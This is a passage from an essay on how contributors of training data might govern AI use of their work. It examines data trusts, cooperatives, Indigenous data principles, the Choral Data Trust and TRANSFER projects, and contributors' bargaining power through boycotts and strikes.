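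Boggio's complaint that "the general public" is too vague a beneficiary to guide trustees is harder to answer. He points out that a trustee could defend giving one drug company exclusive access as the best way to serve the public. Winickoff and Neumann leave such matters to the trust's bylaws, which they want organizers to negotiate with donors beforehand. The vagueness would be worse for AI, since generals and pacifists both believe they are serving the public. Trustees responsible for "public benefit" would have to judge whether a war is just before answering an army's request, which they could avoid if the trust had a narrower purpose such as "developing treatments for disease."

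Boggio also saw an advantage in separating the people who keep the samples from the people who want to use them. A developer that holds contributors' data, trains on it and sells the model has a strong incentive to interpret the contributors' wishes in its own favor, while an independent trustee has less of one.

In 2019 Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, proposed "bottom-up data trusts". Privacy laws such as the GDPR give people the right to see, move and sometimes delete their personal data, but one person using these rights has little effect on a large company. Delacroix and Lawrence suggested that people pool their rights and let a professional trustee exercise them for the whole group. The people who pooled their rights would also be the trust's beneficiaries, and the trustee would owe them undivided loyalty, so Boggio's conflict between donors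 and the public would mostly disappear.

Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different terms, so that people could join one that suited them and move if they changed their minds. A patient might choose a trust that shares scans with any medical researcher, while her pacifist brother chooses one that refuses defense companies, and neither would have to outvote the other. But the more trusts people split into over moral differences, the less data each trust has to bargain with, and a developer could deal with the least demanding one. The trusts would also help the novelist less than the patient, because privacy law protects personal data but does little to protect a published story about a siege. She would have to put her copyrights in the trust instead.

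Alan Chan, Herbie Bradley and Nitarshan Rajkumar proposed a single public trust for training data in 2023. It would collect text from the web, treat it as a shared resource and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. Some mix of regulation, inspection and incentives would lead developers to train only on the trust's data. People would benefit even if nobody could trace their writing to them, which no membership scheme could offer.

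The trust would answer to the public, so the novelist would have a say mainly as a citizen. If the public supported its army, the trust would presumably license data for military models, and she would lose again. A trust that controlled nearly all training data would also be very powerful. A government that controlled the trust could deny data to developers whose models criticized the government.

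### Cooperatives and Indigenous peoples

In a data cooperative, the members own the organization that manages their data and elect its board, usually with one vote each. Nicole and colleagues warn that data trusts can be opaque and can leave beneficiaries with little say in ongoing decisions. They suggest that a cooperative could act as the trustee, which would let people elect those who owe them a trustee's duties.

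The people whose data a cooperative holds are not always its members. The Credit Union Data Exchange pools anonymized records from American credit unions, which are customer-owned banks. Approved investors, retailers and financial technology companies can buy access to the data. Credit unions own the exchange and their leaders hold every board seat, so a customer who objects to a buyer has to raise it with her own credit union. She may be better off than the customer of an ordinary bank, but she has no vote on who uses the data.

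Nicole and colleagues argue that groups should make decisions about data because one person's data are often about other people too. A woman who sends her DNA to a genealogy company reveals something about her brother, and a group photograph shows everyone in it. That is a good reason not to leave everything to individual consent. But if the woman joins a cooperative and her brother doesn't, he still has no say in what happens to the data they share. A cooperative that took the argument seriously would need rules to protect people outside it.

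Indigenous peoples have a different basis for deciding together. The CARE principles, which the International Indigenous Data Sovereignty Interest Group developed and Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues published in 2020, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, people who use Indigenous data should ensure that the community benefits, recognize its authority over the data, account for how they use the data and put the community's rights and wellbeing first. CARE supplements the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data easy to find and reuse but do not cover who should control the data.

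Under these principles, a geneticist who wanted to study the Havasupai's origins would need the tribe's agreement, even if every donor had signed a form broad enough to cover the work. That seems right, because findings about where a people came from also concern members who never gave blood. The organization Local Contexts has created labels that let communities state such conditions. According to Perry and colleagues, the labels stay with the data and record who has authority over the data and what uses they permit.

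The Havasupai had a government, a membership and ways of settling disputes long before Markow arrived. Contributors to a web corpus share only the fact that a program copied their pages. The CARE principles therefore show what these contributors would have to build before their decisions deserved the same respect, but they don't show that any large group of contributors has authority over a model.

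Members of a people also disagree. A Havasupai woman whose son has schizophrenia might want scientists to use her blood to study the disease. A researcher could require permission from both the tribe and the donor, so that neither could consent for the other. The woman might be bitterly disappointed if the tribe refused, but the tribe would have a reason that a stranger on the internet would not, since the results could affect everyone in the canyon.

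### Fifteen choirs and a digital art gallery

In 2024 hundreds of singers from 15 British community choirs recorded a songbook that the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst had composed for AI training. The artists worked with researchers from the French music institute IRCAM and engineers from the company Stability AI to train models that could sing, and exhibited them at the Serpentine gallery in London. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the gallery tried to give the singers a say over the recordings.

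The project is known as the Choral Data Trust, though Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "trust" in quotation marks in its title. The project relied mainly on contracts. A company belonging to the gallery acted as an intermediary between the choirs and anyone who wanted the data. Under a performance rights agreement, the singers would use their legal rights as performers to set terms on who could use the recordings, for what, and with what credit and payment, and the company would enforce those terms. Soloists, whose voices a listener could recognize, could also authorize the company to exercise their privacy rights.

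An independent data steward explained the training to the singers in video meetings and then surveyed them. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training one on the recordings. The singers had agreed to take part in an AI art project, so people with stronger objections may have stayed away. The difference still suggests many cared about who would use their voices and why, much as biobank donors do. They also saw the work as a joint one, with over 92% interested in credit for their choir and 34% in individual credit.

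The steward then invited the singers to vote on possible uses of the recordings. The vote ran on Polis, software that groups people by how they respond to short statements. Thirty-seven people cast just over 700 votes and fell into three groups. One was fairly relaxed about sharing, and the other two opposed public release and profit-making uses. But 90% agreed to share the recordings with users who followed the license, and about 80% were interested in allowing noncommercial uses if users credited the choirs and passed on the same terms.

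Ding and colleagues concluded that a standard noncommercial Creative Commons license would suit the choirs. That license would not satisfy a pacifist singer, because it restricts commercial use but not military use. An army that used the recordings in training exercises, without making money from them, might comply. The performance rights agreement could exclude armies by name, but only if someone raised the matter during the singers' negotiations.

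TRANSFER, the artists' data trust, is much smaller. It began in 2013 as a gallery for digital art and started converting to a cooperative ten years later. The founders were five artists and three "caretakers" who look after the work (Nichole, 2025, *Coop of the Month*). Before adopting their bylaws, they acted out possible disputes to test them.

Each artist keeps an archive on a storage drive in the studio, with encrypted backups on the other members' drives. The cooperative takes a commission when a collector buys a work, and shares the money among members once a year. Every quarter the members vote on spending, new members, proposed projects and how to look after the data. They plan to negotiate AI training terms together, and to set up a formal trust to preserve the art after its makers die.

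Five artists don't need a sophisticated voting system. They meet every month, partly to look at each other's work, and anyone who hates a proposal can say so before the vote. This would not work with five million members. A larger group could still have each artist keep her own files, as these five do, so that she can refuse to send them to a developer even if everyone else agrees.

### Where the contributors' control stops

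Perry and colleagues examined both projects in September 2026 and distinguished three things that a creative community might govern. Storage covers where the work is kept and who can access it. Circulation covers the terms for sharing it, including credit, payment, licensing and withdrawal. Learning covers who may train a model on the work, and who may then hold, adapt, distribute or retire that model. They found that artists had established control over storage and circulation, and in several cases over whether anyone could train on their work, but not over the trained model.

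The choirs agreed to the training, but they don't decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it is shared or what happens to it after the exhibition. In 2024, Ding and colleagues expected to use the singers' votes when negotiating with the AI developers over licenses for both the recordings and the models. The votes were therefore advice to the negotiators and evidently did not give the choirs the final say over the model.

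Perry and colleagues looked at only a handful of arts projects, so other contributors may have done better. But these cases should have been among the easiest. The singers were all known, they had a steward and lawyers, and the artists who wanted to use their voices were sympathetic. If the singers didn't gain control over the model, contributors to a scraped corpus are unlikely to gain it just by being consulted.

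The technology doesn't prevent contributors from controlling a model. The choirs could have agreed to record only if their intermediary owned the weights, or only if an elected committee of singers had to approve any license for the model. A developer would be more likely to accept such a condition from 15 choirs recording a purpose-built songbook than from one novelist among millions, because it couldn't get the same recordings elsewhere. The committee's authority would then come from the contract, so it could refuse on moral grounds to license the model to an army without proving that supplying data gives anyone a claim over the model.

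TRANSFER's artists have begun experimenting with AI models that they own. Ownership lets them decide how their models behave, just as it does for OpenAI. A group of pacifist writers could in principle train a model and forbid all military use of it, but that wouldn't affect the far larger model already trained on their books.

### Low turnout, capture and cost

Thirty-seven voters can't speak with much authority for hundreds of singers. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the project's own account, lists participatory decision-making among its main challenges. Participation would probably fall further in a group of millions, most of whom don't know they are in it. The voters would be those with the strongest feelings.

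Instead of polling every contributor, a developer could pick 1,000 at random, pay them to hear the arguments and then ask them to vote. If nearly all of them took part, their vote would usually come within about three percentage points of the vote if every contributor had done the same. That would be much better evidence of contributors' views than a million votes from volunteers. Random selection requires a list of contributors, which a hospital or a labeling company has but a web scraper doesn't.

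Many contributors may not want to vote. For *Commercialisation fears and preferred forms of governance* (2024), Elphinstone, Walshe and colleagues interviewed 39 Australians about a possible national store of genetic data that companies could use, then ran an experiment with 1,117 others. Nearly all the interviewees wanted a committee to control access. Some would have liked to give consent for each use, but they recognized that frequent requests would burden donors and researchers. In the experiment, once people knew that a public body would run the store and that a committee would restrict it to research on human health, none of the additional safeguards tested, which included financial penalties for misuse, made them more trusting or more willing to donate.

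The experiment suggests that a narrow purpose and a competent committee matter more to most donors than elaborate procedures, though it tested what would encourage people to donate, not what they were owed. A person with an unusual moral objection may need those procedures more than most donors do. In the interviews, 15 of the 19 people who supported the store moderately or fairly strongly wanted to be able to withdraw their data if they thought someone was misusing it, compared with four of the 16 most enthusiastic.

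A steward can also serve someone other than the contributors. The Serpentine commissioned the exhibition and its company represented the choirs, so it had an interest in the work going ahead. An independent data steward and outside lawyers reduced that conflict of interest but did not remove it. User Cooperative has postponed member voting until it has 1.5 million members and $15 million in total revenue, to prevent an early takeover. The precaution is understandable, since a rival could easily enroll a few hundred supporters in a small cooperative, but until voting begins, members have to trust the founders.

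Nicole and colleagues describe another danger. A cooperative paired with an investor-backed company can become a dependent shell if the company controls the money and the technology. A developer could similarly create a contributors' council with no power to refuse anything, then cite its approval whenever someone objected. A legal duty of loyalty, independent funding and published votes would make that harder. The simplest test of the council's independence is whether it has ever stopped the developer from doing something profitable.

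All this costs money. The choirs' project had research grants and lawyers, and TRANSFER has relied on grants from arts and technology foundations. Winickoff and Neumann expected governments or charities to pay for starting a biobank trust, which could later charge researchers for access. Perry and colleagues observe that without such money, the work falls to whoever can afford to do it unpaid, and the people a shared archive is meant to help are often the least able to maintain it. Unlike a retired professor, a labeler with two jobs probably doesn't have time to sit on a data committee every month.

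### Bargaining over data that developers already have

The developer has already copied the novelist's books and can keep its current model whether or not she joins a trust, so she and other writers have little to offer in exchange for a say over that model. Unless a court or a legislature intervenes, they can bargain only over what the developer will want next, such as new books, corrections, recordings, specialist records and ratings.

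Withholding new work can put pressure on a company. In June 2023, Reddit's volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 forums to the public. Ajmani and colleagues describe this as a protest against the company's dealings with AI developers, although many moderators were angrier about new fees that would shut down the apps they used. Reddit kept the fees and warned that it could replace the moderators. Most forums reopened, and in 2024 the company licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. The moderators could close the forums for a few days, but Reddit owned the site and already had the posts.

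Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work or force writers to use AI. Their union postponed the dispute over training on old scripts. The writers could not withdraw scripts the studios already had, but they could limit how the studios used AI because the studios needed new scripts, nearly all the professionals who could write them belonged to one union, and American law protects employees who strike.

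Novelists and illustrators usually work for themselves, so in the United States a joint refusal to license their work could break antitrust law. Farmers once had a similar difficulty, and Nicole and colleagues point out that agricultural cooperatives succeeded partly because Congress gave them special treatment under those laws. Legislators could do the same for people who supply data, allowing them to refuse together, without taking a position on war or the death penalty themselves.

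Labelers have more bargaining power than most contributors because developers keep needing their judgments. If enough of them refused a task, their employer would have to find and train replacements, so a refusal would work best while the necessary skill was scarce. Developers can reduce this pressure by using other models to write and grade examples, and an employer can move the work to a country where people need the money more.

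Withholding data can also harm other people. If doctors kept new scans from every developer to protest against a military contract, patients could miss out on better diagnoses. A trust could avoid some of that harm by continuing to supply developers that accepted its terms. The novelist could withhold only her next book, and the essayist who died in 1950 has nothing new to withhold.
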